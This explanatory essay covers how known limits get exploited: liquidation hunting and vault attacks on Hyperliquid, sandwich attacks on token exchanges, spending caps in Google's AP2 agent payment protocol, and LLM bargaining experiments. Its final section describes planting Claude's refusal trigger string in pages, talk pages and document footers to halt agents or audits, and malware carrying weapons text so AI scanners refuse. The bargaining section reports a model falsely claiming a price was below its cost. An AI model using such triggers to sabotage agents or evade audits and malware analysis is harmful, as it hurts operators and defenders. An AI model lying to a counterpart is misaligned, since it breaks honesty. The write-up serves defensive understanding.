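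Hyperliquid, an exchange that runs on its own blockchain, shows in detail how such a default works. It trades perpetual futures, contracts that follow an asset's price and never expire. The formula in Hyperliquid's *Liquidations* also gives 97.44 for the example. When a position reaches its liquidation price, the exchange first tries to sell it on the open market. If the position is worth more than 100,000 USDC, a token pegged to the dollar, the first order covers only 20% of it. For the next 30 seconds, any further order covers the rest.

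If the first 20% sold at 97.44 without moving the market, the liquidation price of the remainder would drop to 96.81. A rival who wanted the whole position sold would have to push the price down by another 0.6%. In practice, a large sale lowers the price, perhaps by enough that the rival doesn't have to.

If the trader's equity falls below two thirds of the maintenance margin before the market has absorbed the position, a vault takes it over. For the full position in the example, that happens at a price of 96.61. The vault is part of HLP, a pool where users deposit money and share the profits and losses.

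### What outsiders can see

*Public Trader Identity* (2026) reports that Hyperliquid averaged $6.6 billion a day in perpetual futures trading in July 2026, more than a third of the total on decentralised exchanges. All of this activity is public. For *The Limits of Behavioral Early Warning for Copy-Trading Blow-Ups* (2026), researchers downloaded individual accounts' trades, liquidations, and margin deposits and withdrawals without logging in. The accounts are pseudonymous, but a rival who can see a position doesn't need to know who owns it.

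An observer can also check the liquidation rule without relying on the exchange's documentation alone. OtterSec's *Auto reverse-engineering the Hyperliquid risk engine, with some agentic help* describes how security researchers traced the liquidation logic in the exchange's software.

The displayed liquidation price is approximate. It changes with funding payments, which buyers and sellers regularly exchange to keep the contract's price close to the asset's. If a trader uses the same margin for several positions, the liquidation price of each also changes with gains and losses on the others. Liquidation depends on a "mark price" that combines Hyperliquid's order book with prices on other exchanges, so a brief dip on Hyperliquid alone may not trigger a liquidation.

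### Why rivals sell alongside a forced seller

When a trader is about to be forced to sell, rivals may sell first instead of waiting to buy cheaply. *Predatory Trading* (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2005) explains why, using a model in which a few large traders own part of an asset and long-term investors own the rest. The long-term investors buy more only if the price falls, and don't try to profit from short-term swings. Each large trader can hold only a limited number of shares, and there is a limit to how fast they can all trade without extra cost. Then one of the large traders has to sell everything, and the others know it.

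In their numerical example, two traders each hold 8 shares and can hold at most 10. The price starts at 116 and falls by 1 for every share that either of them sells. One must sell all 8 shares. The other sells his own 8 at the same time, driving the price down to 100, and then buys 10, bringing it back to 110. The table compares this with waiting for the forced sale to end and then buying the 2 shares he has room for.

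| | Rival waits, then buys | Rival sells first, then buys |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest price | 108 | 100 |
| Forced seller's revenue | 896 | 864 |
| Rival's net cost of ending with 10 shares | 218 | 186 |

The rival gains 32, which is what the forced seller loses. He can profit by selling even below 110, although he knows the price will end up at 110. He sells his last share for 101 on average and buys it back for 100.50, because the forced seller is still pushing the price down.

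Brunnermeier and Pedersen find that predation is profitable when the market is illiquid and the forced sale is large relative to what the other traders have room to buy. When there are several predators, each wants to buy back before the others, so they stop selling earlier. If one of three traders is in distress, the other two prey on him only if all three have filled at least half of their capacity. Otherwise they start buying immediately and the price rises. In a second example, where a third of the traders are in distress and total capacity is fixed, the price falls 3.3 points below its final level with two predators but less than 0.3 points with eighteen.

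This favours an exchange where everyone can see the positions over one where only a few brokers can. Brunnermeier and Pedersen therefore advise spreading any disclosed information as widely as possible. They still consider disclosure risky, because even with very many predators the forced seller gets less than he would by selling in secret.

Rivals can also cause the distress. In an extended version of the model, a trader must sell once his wealth falls below a threshold, and rivals can push him below it by selling. His forced sale may then bring down other traders who would otherwise have survived. Brunnermeier and Pedersen see a similar pattern in the 1987 stock market crash, when some institutions sold mechanically as prices fell and others sold in anticipation. They recommend keeping risk rules confidential and flexible, which a trader on Hyperliquid can't do with the exchange's liquidation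 rule.

### When announcing a sale makes it cheaper

Admati and Pfleiderer's older theory, in *Sunshine Trading and Financial Market Equilibrium* (1991), shows that traders who announce the size of their orders in advance typically pay less to trade. Buyers normally demand a discount from a large seller because they worry that the seller knows something bad about the asset. They have less reason to demand one if they can tell that the seller only needs cash. An announcement also gives buyers time to get their money ready. The effect on other traders' costs is ambiguous.

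The two theories assume different reasons why buyers stay away. In Admati and Pfleiderer's case, buyers fear that the seller is better informed, and an announcement can remove that fear. In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model, the large traders already know that the sale is forced, but too few traders have room to buy. Brunnermeier and Pedersen say that announcing a sale helps the seller if there is enough unused capacity to buy, and otherwise invites predation.

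Publishing a liquidation price also differs from announcing a sale because it shows rivals how to bring the sale about. A leveraged trader will be forced to sell only if the price reaches that level, whereas someone who announces that he will sell 1,000 shares on Tuesday will sell them whatever his rivals do.

Announced orders do seem to be cheaper on Hyperliquid. Barone and Lillo (2026), in *Trading in the Sunshine or in the Shade*, studied orders that the exchange automatically splits into small pieces and executes at 30-second intervals. Everyone can see each order's direction, total size and duration from the start. They compared 465,000 of these with 4.3 million large orders that traders had split up themselves, unannounced. At typical volatility, a visible order moved the price about 0.09 percentage points less than a comparable unannounced one. While visible orders were running, other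 traders placed more offers on the side of the market that could absorb them, which is the opposite of predation.

Forced sales may go worse than these visible orders. Traders chose to make the orders visible, and those who knew something valuable probably chose not to. The typical visible order made up only 0.45% of trading while it ran, compared with 3.4% for a hidden one. Barone and Lillo adjust for such differences, but a liquidation arrives all at once, when the price is already moving against the seller. They also didn't find, using market-wide measures, that announcing saves more where informed trading is a bigger problem, as the theory predicts.

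### The hunt for a Bitcoin short-seller

In mid-March 2025, traders on social media openly organised an attempt to liquidate a short-seller on Hyperliquid who, according to press reports at the time, had bet several hundred million dollars against Bitcoin. A short-seller loses money when the price rises, and the exchange liquidates his position by buying, so the traders wanted to push the price up. He added several million dollars of margin, and the attempt failed.

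For a short position, the liquidation price is

P = P₀(1 + 1/L) / (1 + m).

Bitcoin's maximum leverage on Hyperliquid was 40x by then, and the maintenance margin is half the initial margin at maximum leverage, or 1.25%. A trader who shorts $400 million of bitcoin at that leverage puts up $10 million of his own money, and a 1.23% rise in the price liquidates the position. If he adds $4 million of margin, the price has to rise 2.22%, nearly twice as far.

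The defence is also cheaper than the attack. The trader gets the extra $4 million back if the price comes down, while the hunters have to buy enough Bitcoin to move its price on several exchanges and may lose money when they sell it. They can see each deposit but not how much more he has in reserve. As long as he adds money faster than they can raise the price, they can't force him into a pinned state. The attack works better against someone who has run out of cash or is asleep.

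The added margin saved this short-seller only if Bitcoin later rose above his original liquidation price. If it didn't, the hunt would have failed anyway. The deposit made the hunters' task harder, but their failure alone doesn't prove that it saved him.

### A trader who triggered his own liquidation

A few days earlier, another trader had used the liquidation rule against the exchange's vault. On 12 March 2025 he held a 50x leveraged bet that the price of Ether would rise. The Block's *HYPE drops 8.5% amid $4 million HLP vault loss* (2025) cites an estimate by the analytics firm Lookonchain of 160,234 Ether, or about $307 million, while The Defiant's *Whale’s Nine Figure ETH Liquidation Costs Hyperliquid $4 Million* gives 113,000 Ether. Selling either amount at once would have pushed the price down and reduced his profit.

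He withdrew margin instead. Arkham's *Hyperliquid Whale Passes $4M Loss to HLP Vault* (2025) explains that each withdrawal raised his liquidation price, until the market reached it at $1,915. The vault took over the position and lost about $4 million closing it. According to Lookonchain, the trader had deposited $15.23 million and withdrew $17.09 million, a profit of $1.86 million.

The earlier example shows how this can pay. A trader buys at 100 with 5 of his own money, and the price rises to 110, so his equity is now 15. If he has to leave only a twentieth of the position's value, 5.50, he can withdraw 9.50. Doing so raises his liquidation price from 97.44 to 107.18. Even if he then loses the remaining 5.50, he is 4.50 ahead, and somebody else has to sell the position.

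Hyperliquid said there had been no exploit, only a user who withdrew profits, "which lowered their margin, and was liquidated". It lowered the maximum leverage to 40 times for Bitcoin and 25 times for Ether. Halving the limit for Ether doubled the maintenance margin. On a $307 million position, the most the vault could receive from the trader's remaining margin as a buffer rose from about $2 million to about $4 million.

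Hyperliquid also restricted withdrawals. Cointelegraph's *Hyperliquid ups margin requirements after $4 million liquidation loss* quotes a statement announcing a 20% margin requirement on certain positions from 15 March. Under the current rule, given in Hyperliquid's *Margining*, a trader who withdraws must leave margin of at least 10% of the value of his open positions. The trader in the example would have to leave 11 of his 15, so he could withdraw only 4, less than the 5 he put in. After a bigger price rise he could still withdraw more than he put in, but the price would then have to fall by 7.7% before the exchange liquidated him. For some assets, Hyperliquid doesn't let traders withdraw margin while a position is open.

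### JELLY and the vault's duty to take over

Two weeks later, traders exploited the vault's duty again, this time using JELLY, an obscure token whose price was much easier to move than Ether's. *Hyperliquid Attack by the Numbers* (2025), published on a community wiki sympathetic to the exchange, reconstructs the events of 26 March from transaction records.

Shortly before 13:00 UTC, one account bet against about 430 million JELLY, worth $4.1 million. Behnke (2025), in *Explained*, puts the token's entire market value at about $25 million. Two other accounts took almost exactly the opposite bet. Whoever controlled all three accounts had almost nothing at stake in the price, since a gain on one side would cancel a loss on the other. But the exchange treated each account separately, so they could leave the losing side to the vault.

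At 13:03:01 the short-seller asked to withdraw his available margin. The exchange liquidated him 43 seconds later, and the vault took over a short position of 398 million JELLY at an average price of 1.13 cents. The attackers then bought JELLY elsewhere, and its price rose to about 5 cents within the hour. Each one-cent rise cost the vault about $4 million on paper and earned the accounts on the other side about as much.

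CoinDesk (2025) reported a peak loss of $13.5 million, which implies a price of about 4.5 cents. It also gave a price of 50 cents, which must be an error, because the vault would then have lost nearly $200 million. According to the wiki, the vault, which held roughly $290 million, could have lost everything. This position alone would have caused that only at a price of about 74 cents, almost fifteen times the level the attackers reached.

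The vault couldn't escape as the Bitcoin short-seller had. The rules required it to take over the position, and buying back 398 million JELLY in a thin market would have driven the price even higher. More money would only have let it survive longer while its losses grew. The attackers had to know when the vault would take over and which outside prices Hyperliquid used. Three of the largest exchanges in its price formula didn't list JELLY, so a few smaller markets and the exchange Bybit largely determined the price.

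At about 15:00, the validators who maintain the exchange's blockchain voted to end trading in JELLY. They set the closing price at 0.95 cents, the price at which the short-seller had entered, although the market price was several times higher. FXStreet's *Hyperliquid escapes liquidity crisis following JELLYJELLY short squeeze, delists token* (2025) reports that this turned the vault's loss into a profit of $703,000. The low closing price also erased the paper profits of everyone who had bet on a rise. Hyperliquid promised to compensate users other than those it had flagged, and according to the wiki, they were paid as if the price had been 3.76 cents.

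Nobody who had studied the vault's published rules could have counted on the validators to rescue it. But traders had also relied on those rules, and Blockworks criticised the validators for choosing the closing price themselves. Anyone predicting what Hyperliquid will do in a crisis now has to allow for another vote, which makes attacks riskier and honest traders' winnings less certain.

Hyperliquid later changed the rules so that the vault would depend less on such votes. According to the wiki, it capped the share of the pool that the liquidator vault can use and limited the total size of positions in a token based on the token's market value. If the vault's losses exceed a threshold, the exchange now closes profitable positions on the other side, a procedure called autodeleveraging. This could close an attacker's own winning positions before he has pushed the price as far as he wanted.

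### Steering or an ordinary price move

The evidence of steering is strong in the JELLY case, because opposite bets of nearly equal size, followed by a withdrawal and a liquidation within a minute, make little sense as ordinary trading. The wiki also traces earlier trials by the same accounts, including one on 21 March, when an account tried to withdraw about $703,000 from a bet on a rising price but no liquidation followed. It is less certain who bought the tokens that drove up the price after the JELLY liquidation, since other traders could see the vault's position and had their own reason to buy.

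The Ether trader's withdrawals show that he moved his own liquidation price towards the market, but not that he moved the market. We have to infer his intention from the advantage he gained. The people who hunted the Bitcoin short-seller declared their intention publicly but never forced the liquidation.

Most liquidations can be explained without anyone deliberately pushing the price. On 10 October 2025, Hyperliquid liquidated positions worth $2.1 billion in 12 minutes. *Slippage-at-Risk (SaR)* (2026) treats this as a case of market stress, in which forced sales overwhelmed the available buyers. Some traders may have sold early to profit from the forced sales, as Brunnermeier and Pedersen's predators do, but that would not show that they started the fall. A drop through a series of liquidation levels looks the same on a price chart whether or not someone caused it deliberately.

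No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured liquidation hunting directly. *Autodeleveraging* (2025) notes that its author knew of no formal study of liquidations on perpetual futures exchanges. A lack of data is a large part of the problem on ordinary exchanges. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026), a study of seven waves of Bitcoin liquidations, had to infer forced sales during the day from their effects because Binance no longer publishes records of individual liquidations.

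Hyperliquid's public records would allow a better test. Researchers could check whether particular accounts repeatedly sell just before the price reaches a large trader's liquidation level and buy back during the forced sale. Because many traders sell in any falling market, researchers would have to compare these accounts' trades with their trades during similar price falls when nobody was close to liquidation. They would also need to collect the data continuously, because the exchange's public interface returns only the latest 10,000 or so trades for each account.

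## Buyers whose price limits are known

Unlike a trader being liquidated by an exchange, a buyer with a spending cap still decides for himself, and may accept any price up to the cap or walk away. But if he wants the goods and can't get them cheaper elsewhere, a seller who knows the cap can ask for exactly that amount and expect him to pay. The buyer's preferences then determine his choice, as they do for the courier who drives at exactly the speed limit because he is paid per delivery.

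This is easiest to measure on automated exchanges for digital tokens, where orders usually state the worst price the sender will accept and strangers can often read them before they execute.

### The sandwich trade

An automated exchange holds a pool of two tokens, A and B, and sets its price by the constant-product rule: the amount of A times the amount of B must be the same after a trade as before. If the pool holds x of A and y of B, a user who pays in Δx of A receives

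Δy = y Δx / (x + Δx)

of B. In the version with fees, which *The Walls Have Ears* (2025) gives, only the part of Δx that remains after the fee counts.

Other people's trades may change the price before the user's order executes, so the user sets a slippage tolerance, the maximum percentage by which the result may fall short of the quote. If the shortfall would be larger, the exchange cancels the order.

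Suppose the pool holds 1,000,000 of each token, there are no fees, and a user sells 10,000 A with a tolerance of 1%. The quote is 9,901 B, so the user will accept no less than 9,802 B. On many networks the order first waits in a public queue called the mempool. An attacker who sees it there can carry out a "sandwich" by placing one trade before it and one after it.

| Trade | A in the pool afterwards | B in the pool afterwards |
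|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Attacker sells 5,063 A for 5,037 B | 1,005,063 | 994,963 |
| User sells 10,000 A for 9,802 B | 1,015,063 | 985,161 |
| Attacker sells 5,037 B for 5,164 A | 1,009,899 | 990,198 |

The attacker ends up 101 A ahead. The user receives 99 B less than his quote, which at the final price is worth the same 101 A. To find the size a of his first sale, the attacker sets the user's proceeds equal to the minimum,

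10¹⁶ / ((1,000,000 + a)(1,010,000 + a)) = 9,801.98,

and solves for a. If he sold more, the exchange would cancel the user's order and he would gain nothing. If he sold less, he would leave the user some of the 99 B. His best trade therefore pushes the user exactly to the limit.

A fee of 0.3% per trade reduces the attacker's gain to about 70 A. It also completely protects orders below roughly 0.3% of the pool, here 3,000 A. The attacker profits from the price movement that the user's order causes, and orders this small don't move the price enough to cover the fees on his two trades.

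The user can protect himself by setting a lower tolerance, but his order then fails more often. The exchange treats an attacker's sale like any other, so the attacker's most profitable sale is the same size as the largest honest sale that could happen without making the order fail.

| Tolerance | Minimum accepted (B) | Largest earlier sale the order survives (A) | Attacker's gain without fees (A) |
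|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9,891 | 503 | 10 |
| 0.5% | 9,851 | 2,522 | 50 |
| 1% | 9,802 | 5,063 | 101 |
| 2% | 9,703 | 10,203 | 202 |

At 0.1%, a stranger who happens to sell 600 A first will cancel the order without meaning to.

### What attackers have earned

The newest measurement, *No Place to Hide* (Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues, 2026), covers six networks from July 2023 to June 2026. Its totals include only sandwich attacks on orders that had some protection, such as a private route to the computers that assemble transactions into blocks. They exclude ordinary attacks on Ethereum's public mempool.

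| Network | Sandwiches | Bots | Profitable before network fees | Net profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solana | 28.0 million | 8,631 | 88.0% | $345.2 million |
| Tron | 38,567 | 12 | 95.4% | $642,542 |
| Ethereum | 30,607 | 7 | 91.9% | $254,566 |
| Base | 1,889 | 4 | 97.2% | $2,416 |
| Arbitrum and Monad | 0 | 0 | – | – |

On Solana this comes to about $12 per sandwich. Users lost more than the attackers gained because the attackers paid the pools' fees out of what they took.

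A bot that constantly buys and sells will sometimes trade on both sides of a stranger's order by chance, which can look like a sandwich. Heimbach and colleagues therefore kept a bot only if it had at least 100 apparent sandwiches, at least 60% of them made money, and they made up at least a quarter of its activity. *How to Serve Your Sandwich?* (2026) shows why such a filter is needed. It examined rollups, networks that process transactions separately and record the results on Ethereum, and found that the median suspected sandwich lost money after costs. Most of the suspected sandwiches weren't real attacks, which fits the small count on Base and the zero on Arbitrum, both of which are rollups.

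A profitable sandwich doesn't prove that the attacker pushed the user to his minimum. Attackers of protected orders often have to trade without seeing them, and only 0.25% of the Ethereum sandwiches in the table were placed immediately around the victim. In Ethereum's public mempool, where attackers can read the order and pay for their position in the sequence, 98.9% of sandwiches were profitable. The difference from 91.9% roughly indicates the combined value of seeing the order and controlling the sequence.

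### Hiding the order until it executes

An attacker can't calculate his first sale from an order he can't see, so many networks and services now try to keep orders secret. Heimbach and colleagues traced several ways attackers still learn about them. On Solana, the evidence at first pointed to some of the validators, who assemble the blocks, and from 2025 on to the applications through which users trade. Ethereum sometimes discards a block after broadcasting it, which exposed 2,875 private orders. Attackers sandwiched these orders 2,576 times. Some victims on Base traded so regularly that an attacker could predict their orders without seeing them.

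Other services show orders to selected traders, who bid for the right to trade immediately afterwards and pass part of their profit to the user. One such service, MEVBlocker, mixes in decoy orders and removes the user's slippage tolerance before showing an order to bidders, though the limit still applies to the trade.

Hiding only part of an order may do little to protect it. *How Much Must a Private Mempool Hide?* (2026) examines when an attacker who knows only a range for the order's size can be certain that his sandwich attack will work. This depends on the pool's reserve, the tolerance, the attacker's fixed cost and the smallest size in the range. The largest size is irrelevant, because a larger order still executes after a slightly larger first sale by the attacker.

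Suppose an attacker in the pool above knows that someone is about to sell at least 5,000 A with a tolerance of 1%. He can safely sell 5,050 A first, whatever the order's exact size. If the order turns out to be 10,000 A, he gains almost as much as he would have if he had known the size. Even keeping the size completely secret does not protect the seller if everyone knows that orders of this kind are never small, and an attacker who accepts an occasional failure can ignore the smallest orders.

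Changing how an exchange processes orders can help more. *Quantifying Sub-Optimality in Routing for Automated Market Makers* (2026) reports a negligible share of sandwiched trades for CoWSwap, an exchange that collects orders and has specialists compete to settle them in batches, and a larger share for services that send orders through the public mempool. *Equal Opportunity* (2025) proposes a different rule for ordering transactions. In its example, an attacker who gains $800 under existing rules can expect to gain much less under the new one, and might lose $400.

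### What Google's payment protocol shows a seller

People have begun to let AI agents shop for them, and such an agent needs a spending limit that others can check. Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) for this purpose in September 2025. IBM's *AI gets a wallet* gives the example of a user who wants to buy concert tickets the moment they go on sale. The user signs a mandate, a digital instruction that states the price limit and other conditions in advance. PayPal calls this first version of the mandate an Intent Mandate and says it can include a budget. Google has since donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login and authentication standards, and published version 0.2, according to The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance*.

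The new version splits the user's instructions into two mandates. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the merchant receives a Checkout Mandate proving that the agent may buy these particular items. A separate Payment Mandate goes to the company that supplies the card or account details, the payment network and the merchant's payment processor. The standard constraints in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* place the maximum price and total budget in the Payment Mandate, and only the permitted merchants and items in the Checkout Mandate. In the documentation's sample purchase of $199 trainers under a $200 cap, the Checkout Mandate includes the price but not the cap.

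AP2 is therefore designed not to reveal the cap to the seller. The merchant also has to sign the price before the agent presents a mandate, so a merchant who later learned the cap couldn't use it to set the price of that sale.

The separation has gaps, though. The documentation allows a merchant to act as its own payment processor or to supply the payment credentials, and such a merchant would receive the Payment Mandate. It also leaves companies free to share mandates under agreements outside AP2. A merchant that learns the cap in either way could use it in later sales. This matters most for repeat purchases, because a user can sign a mandate that allows, for example, one payment a month for a year. If the first month costs $60 and the merchant then learns that the cap is $100, it knows how far it can raise the price.

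A seller may not need the document to find an agent's price limit. One of AP2's examples is an instruction to buy a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100. If a shop notices that an agent looks at the shoes every day and never buys them at $130, it can lower the price by $5 a day. The agent will buy at the first price below its cap, so the shop will sell for less than $5 under the most the agent would pay. This takes time, and the shop risks losing the sale to a cheaper competitor.

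The cap matters less when there are competitors. If two shops sell the same shoes and both know the cap, each has a reason to undercut the other. AP2 helps because a merchant can't tell from the mandate whether it is the only shop the agent may use. The agent shows each merchant only that this merchant is on the list of permitted merchants, and the list may contain decoy entries that hide its length.

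AP2 comes closest to letting an agent prove that a price is within budget without revealing the budget. Its selective disclosure lets the agent withhold parts of a mandate that a recipient doesn't need, but whoever checks the amount still sees the maximum. A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing the data behind it, could show that the price is below a hidden maximum. The payment companies would then have no cap to pass on. The shop that lowers its price by $5 a day could still learn the maximum from the agent's refusals.

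### Bargaining with a known budget

An agent may also reveal its budget in conversation, or meet a seller that already knows it. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) had two copies of the same language model bargain over a single item. The seller has a private cost and the buyer has a private value, the most the item is worth to the buyer. They exchange two, four or six messages, and the last one can only accept or reject. The experiment used ten models and 15 pairs of costs and values, with each side starting once.

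In one condition, each agent learned only that a mutually profitable price existed, while in another, both learned the seller's exact cost and the buyer's exact value. When GPT-5.1 played a seller who made the only offer, exact information raised its share of the gains in completed deals from 68.8% to 97.3%. For an item that costs the seller $50 and is worth $100 to the buyer, that would raise the price from $84.40 to $98.65, very close to the buyer's limit.

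When the buyer made the only offer, the same information reduced the GPT-5.1 seller's share from 27.4% to 0.4%, since the buyer now knew the seller's cost. Erdogan and colleagues also ran a version in which only the seller received the exact figures. When there were two messages and the seller started, sellers gained more than in the first condition for all ten models. When the buyer started, the seller could only accept or refuse and had little use for the buyer's limit, and sellers' gains stayed the same or fell for nine of the ten models.

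Online shops mostly resemble the case that is bad for the buyer, because the merchant names a price and the agent can only accept it or leave. More room to negotiate often helps the side that doesn't start. With six messages and exact information on both sides, the GPT-5.1 seller's share fell to 74.5% when it started and rose to 32.6% when it didn't. The extra room made little difference with Grok 4.7, whose sellers still took 98.7% when they started.

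These figures come from a small set of invented markets, and the models ran at a low reasoning setting. They show that current models will exploit a known limit, but the loss varies too much between models to predict its size for a real shop.

The experimenters supplied the budgets in these tests. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) trained a seller to infer buyers' budgets from the dialogue. In one example, three buyers had hidden budgets of $17.64, $25.83 and $38.37, and all had to open at about 25% to 30% of the list price so that their first offers wouldn't reveal their budgets. The trained seller talked to all three, noticed that two never raised their offers, and spent its remaining messages on the third, who had the highest budget. An untrained seller, facing different budgets, settled early with a lower-budget buyer at close to cost. This is a single pair of transcripts,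 and the trained seller identified which buyer had the highest budget, not how much that buyer could pay. Still, it learned something about the buyers' budgets from their willingness to raise their offers, without any of them stating a budget.

A buyer's offers can come close to its limit. In one negotiation in Erdogan and colleagues' study, a GPT-5.1 buyer with a value of 26.6 offered 23.3, then 25, then 26. The seller, Claude Sonnet 5, had a cost of 22.4 but falsely claimed that 25 was below its cost. It also rejected 26, so both sides lost a profitable deal.

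Models can also break their own limits. Claude Sonnet 5 tried 13 times to accept a deal that would have left it worse off than no deal, usually while writing reasoning that favored rejection. The experiment's software blocked all 13 attempts. AP2 similarly uses ordinary code outside the language model to check the cap. This protects the user from overspending, and it also means that anyone who has learned the cap can rely on it more.

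### Setting a lower cap

A price cap that the seller knows and can't raise helps the buyer because it works like a final offer. The seller can charge up to the cap but no more, so the user should set it below what the item is worth to him.

Suppose the item is worth $150 to him, and the lowest price the seller would accept is equally likely to be anywhere between $50 and $150. The seller knows the cap c and charges it whenever it covers his lowest price. The user's average gain is then

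(150 − c) × (c − 50) / 100.

| Cap | Chance of a purchase | User's gain if he buys | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150 | 100% | $0 | $0 |
| $120 | 70% | $30 | $21 |
| $100 | 50% | $50 | $25 |
| $80 | 30% | $70 | $21 |

The best cap is $100, and at that level half of all purchases fail, including many that would have benefited both sides. A user who urgently needs the item will want a higher cap, and a seller who knows this can expect a higher cap.

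The advantage also depends on the cap being final. AP2 lets a merchant interrupt a purchase and bring the user back to approve it. A merchant who suspects that the user would pay more than the cap could refuse to sell at that price and ask the user directly to pay more.

### Auctions in which the limit does no harm

The harm from a known limit also depends on how the price is set. Erdogan and colleagues tested a market in which three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price, and matched pairs traded halfway between their two prices. When only the sellers learned everyone's exact values and costs, the sellers' share of the gains rose in all four models tested. When everyone learned them, sellers in all ten models set higher markups over their costs and most buyers offered less, so many profitable trades failed. With Claude Opus 5.5, the traders then realised 64.1% of the possible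 gains, compared with 94.6% when they knew only the ranking of values and costs.

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. A bidder's own bid affects whether he wins but not what he pays, so he can safely bid his true limit. If one agent bids $100 and the next bids $80, the first buys at $80. A seller who learns of the $100 bid still gets $80 if he had already set his reserve price, the lowest price he will accept.

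If the seller can change the reserve after seeing the bids, he will set it at $99.99. He can get the same result by bidding $99.99 under another name. Like the first trade in a sandwich attack, this bid moves the price to just inside the victim's limit. A rival bidder who knows the limit could do this too, but he would gain from it only if he wanted to hurt the winner or had an arrangement with the seller. An agent that reveals its limit in such an auction therefore needs someone other than the seller to hold the reserve price and check that every bid comes from a real buyer.

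## An AI model with a documented refusal trigger

A language model can refuse almost any request, and AI companies rely on this. They train their models to refuse harmful requests, and some add classifiers, which are separate programs that cut off an answer if it seems dangerous. Until May 2026, Anthropic also had a published string of characters that made its Claude models stop with a refusal. The company meant it for testing, but it worked for anyone who could get Claude to read it.

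### Why Anthropic published the string

Claude can send its answer to an application piece by piece, which is called streaming. Starting with the Claude 4 models, a classifier can interrupt an answer partway through. According to *Handle streaming refusals*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, as of September 2025 the application then receives the text Claude has already produced and a code that marks a refusal, but no message for the user. The application has to detect the code, tell the user what happened and remove the refused part of the conversation before continuing.

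Developers need to test how their applications handle refusals before customers encounter them. They could send a prompt that breaks Anthropic's rules, but the classifier might not catch it every time. The documentation offered a special string to send instead. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, calls it a great tool for quality testing because it reliably produced the same refusal.

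In the forum discussion *Blocking Claude*, contributors compared the trigger to EICAR, a harmless file that antivirus programs have long flagged on purpose. But an antivirus program can flag the file and go on to the next one, whereas Claude ended the whole conversation.

### How outsiders used it

A language model receives its instructions, the user's question and any documents as one run of text, so the string also worked in a web page or support ticket that Claude had opened. Normally nobody could list all the answers Claude might give, but with the string in its input, Claude could only refuse. The string pinned Claude by fallback, as a person standing in front of a driverless taxi pins the taxi. An adversary didn't need to know what task Claude was doing, only that it would read text the adversary could edit. Frichette adds that an adversary could also use the string to find out whether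 a service ran on Claude.

Some site owners used the trigger string to try to keep Claude out. The blogger Aphyr added it to every page of a personal site to reduce spam written by language models, and Claude then paused the chat when asked about those pages. In Aphyr's tests, the string worked only if the page formatted it as code, and Claude often read a stored copy instead of the latest version. In February 2026, cerement posted the string on another personal site in *of agents and refusals*. The string also affects readers who only want a summary, and it doesn't block other companies' models.

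The string could also stop an unattended agent. *The Refusal String Attack*, by clawtom, describes a scheduled agent that regularly fetched its own Wikipedia talk page. Someone put the string there, with a comment about testing the "claude killswitch". After that, the agent's session ended every time it fetched the page. There was no error message, so the failure looked like a timeout or a bug, and finding the cause took twelve hours. The agent, an AI system built on Claude, wrote this account itself, which is a reason for some caution. But the silent failure fits Anthropic's description of a refusal without a message.

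A company under audit could benefit from such a failure. In *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches*, Olejnik considers an automated assessment in which Claude reads a document and decides which checks to run. If the document's footer contains the string, Claude stops before any check starts, and the surrounding software may then record the assessment as complete. Frichette warns that a user of a shared service could put the string in their own sessions to escape a compliance bot. He also cites malware that used the technique, but doesn't say whether it stopped any analysis.

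### Why one refusal led to the next

When an application continues a conversation with Claude, it usually resends the earlier messages along with the new one. If Claude opens a web page containing the string while answering a message, it refuses. When the user then asks something harmless, the application sends the new question with the stored conversation, including the web page. Claude refuses again because the string is still in the input, and it keeps refusing until someone removes the page from the history.

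This probably explains why the Wikipedia agent was so hard to repair. Its logs showed violations of Anthropic's usage policy, so the agent and its operator first suspected its assigned work and removed the Wikipedia task. The agent kept failing because its saved history still contained the string. The operator had to clear the history and add a filter that replaced the string before Claude could read it.

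By 13 May 2026, Anthropic's *Streaming refusals* no longer mentioned the string, and Frichette reports that the string no longer caused a refusal as of that month. Anthropic kept its advice to reset the conversation because classifier refusals persist in the same way.

Removing the string took a convenient test away from developers. A contributor to *Blocking Claude* had suggested a narrower fix, in which Claude would ignore the string in material it fetched with its tools but still react to it in a developer's prompt. This would have kept the test and protected the Wikipedia agent, but not an application that pastes its users' text into the prompt.

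### Refusals that follow from safety rules

An adversary can still cause a refusal by writing something that Claude's safeguards treat as dangerous. *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026) describes a version of Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through shared software packages. Its file opened with a long passage about classified weapons documents, meant to make an AI scanner refuse to answer instead of persuading it that the file is safe, as attackers usually try to do.

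According to Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026), at least one malware developer has added text about nuclear and biological weapons to spyware, in a comment that the computer skips when it runs the program. The security company ESET found a decoy request for help building a nuclear weapon in a script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, used against a target in Ukraine. These cases show what the attackers tried, but not that they got past a victim's defences.

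Cohen tested the trick by giving the Shai-Hulud file to several models. Claude's guardrail blocked the analysis every time, whether he used the chatbot, the programming interface or a coding agent. Google's Gemini refused through its programming interface but identified the malware in its chatbot. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a copy of Qwen on a local computer read the whole file and pointed out both the malware and the planted text. In the blocked cases, the model had begun to describe the suspicious code when the guardrail deleted its answer.

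A refusal triggered by safety rules is therefore harder to predict than one triggered by the test string. Anthropic had documented how Claude would respond to the string, while an attacker who plants weapons text has to know which model will read it and how the operator has set it up. Vendors also change their guardrails without notice. But the attacker can buy access to the same models and run Cohen's test before releasing anything.

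Models also refuse harmless requests, which *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces to safety training. Developers train a model on harmful requests paired with refusals. These requests also contain harmless wording, and the model learns to associate that wording with refusing. A model trained to refuse questions about breaking into a server might refuse one about repairing it. In the study, the harmless requests that models refused were closer to such wording in the models' internal representations than the harmless requests they answered.

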